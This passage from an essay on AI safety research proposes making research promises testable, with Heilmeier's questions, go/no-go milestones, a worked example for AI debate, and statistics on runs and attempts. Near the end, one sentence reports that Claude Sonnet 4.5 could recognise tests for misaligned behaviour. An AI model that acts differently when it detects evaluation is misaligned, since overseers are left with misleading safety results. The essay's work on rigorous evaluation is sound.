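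### Heilmeier's questions and go/no-go decisions

Research agencies have faced the same problem for decades. George Heilmeier, who ran the US defence research agency DARPA in the mid-1970s, expected people proposing a project to answer a short list of questions, which the agency still uses:

1. What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
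3. What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed?
4. Who cares, and what difference will success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. How much will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What are the midterm and final "exams" for checking success?

For sparse autoencoders, answering the second question would have brought up linear probes at the start. The last question calls for two exams because a project can fail the first before all its money is spent.

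Agencies often enforce this with go/no-go milestones. They split a project into phases and agree on a measurable target for each. At the end of a phase, a programme manager, not the researchers, decides whether to fund the next one. In OpenAI's plan, by contrast, the company both made the promise and controlled the money.

A precise target can still be too easy to meet. In 1971, DARPA's speech programme set a five-year goal of understanding connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and less than 10% error. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the goal in 1976. But the rules allowed an artificial grammar, and Harpy accepted only a narrow range of sentences, which made the words much easier to guess.

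### What a usable promissory note contains

These cases suggest six parts.

- **The exact failure.** The note should name the result that the new version will reverse, such as a score on a published test.
- **The test and the baseline.** The note should fix both in advance. Amodei's goal had neither.
- **The resources.** Supporters should state the people, models and computing power they need, with a method of counting them. OpenAI's 20% shows why the method matters.
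- **The expiry date or number of attempts.** After that point, the promise no longer counts in the method's favour.
- **The judge.** Someone who did not build the new version should run the final test, preferably on data that the builders have never seen.
- **The consequence.** The note should say what will change if the method fails, for example that a developer will stop relying on it in safety arguments.

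Debate is a good worked example. In Google's early training runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate and the other player's accuracy collapsed. Supporters could promise to fix this as follows, though no team has made this promise and the numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Failure | A trained critic with no word limit overwhelms a weaker judge. |
| Test | Hard programming problems with hidden answers. The judge's Matthews coefficient must stay within 0.1 of its starting value at 20 checks spread over training, and the solver must finish within one point of its best accuracy. |
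| Baselines | The same judge with no critic, and with a critic limited to 100 words. |
| Resources | Eight training runs for each of four conditions, including one that rewards correct answers. |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027, or five attempts at the final test, whichever comes first. |
| Judge | An outside team that keeps the final problems secret. |
| Consequence | Developers stop counting debate as supervision for work whose flaws take a long critique to explain. |

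The run with correct answers shows whether the task leaves room for improvement. If it raises the solver's accuracy by less than, say, ten points, the problems are too easy. The team then has to choose harder ones before the test begins, because a judge can stay accurate on problems it can already solve.

The number of runs also affects how small a gap the test can detect. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of about one point across identical runs. With eight runs per condition, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5 points, so the test can detect a gap of about one point. Google's main comparison used three runs against four, which gives a standard error of 0.76 points under the same assumption, so it can detect a gap of about 1.5 points.

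If nobody pays for the 32 runs by the end of 2027, the note expires without a result. Supporters could then no longer cite the expected fix as a reason to trust debate, though the expiry wouldn't show that debate fails.

The VINC-S team, by contrast, only hoped that the method would work better on "more capable models". They could have named a model size and a date for rerunning the same 12 tasks, and required VINC-S to beat difference in means by 0.05, instead of the 0.018 they found. Anyone with the new model could then have run the test, even if the original team had moved on.

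### Counting time, attempts or compute

A calendar date is the easiest limit to check, but far more research now gets done in a year than before. Anthropic's automated system was measured against the combined findings of hundreds of bounty hunters. If AI systems can also write and test new versions of a method, a promise that once needed two years may need only a few months, so its expiry date should be that much earlier.

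Counting attempts doesn't fully solve this, because when attempts are easy to make, useless variants get more chances to pass by luck. With 200 variants, a team that wanted to keep the overall chance of a false success at 5% would have to reduce the chance for each variant to about 0.025%, which requires a very large test.

Computing power measures the effort behind a promise better than the number of variants does. But companies rarely publish how much they use, and a method that is missing one good idea may not need much computing power.

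It is probably best to combine a date with a limit on attempts at the final test. A team could then try thousands of variants on its own practice data without using up any attempts. With five attempts, each with a 1% chance of passing a useless variant, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The rule for lowering confidence can also use attempts instead of years.

The limit on attempts works only if the outside team reports just pass or fail, because detailed scores would help the builders adjust their next variant to the secret problems.

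### Easy milestones

Researchers who will be judged by their milestones have a reason to choose easy ones. Stating the probability of success in advance helps reveal when they have. Anthropic reported "moderate confidence" in its jailbreak-finding goal, which is useful but too vague to check. If a company gives ten independent goals a 70% chance each and achieves all ten, the goals were probably easier than it made them sound, because that would happen only 2.8% of the time if the estimates were right.

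Milestones can also be too hard. Gao reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of interpretability, so these measures can't yet show whether one method is better than another. Heilmeier's midterm exam can use a weaker measure on which methods already differ, and his final exam can use the strict one. A team that passes the midterm gets more time, but it still has to pass the final to keep its promise.

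Whoever reported the original failure is a good person to write the test, because they have no reason to make it easy. They might make it unfair, so supporters of the method need a chance to object before the work starts. The same people should check the proxy task with each new generation of models. For example, tests for misaligned behaviour became much less informative once Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise them.
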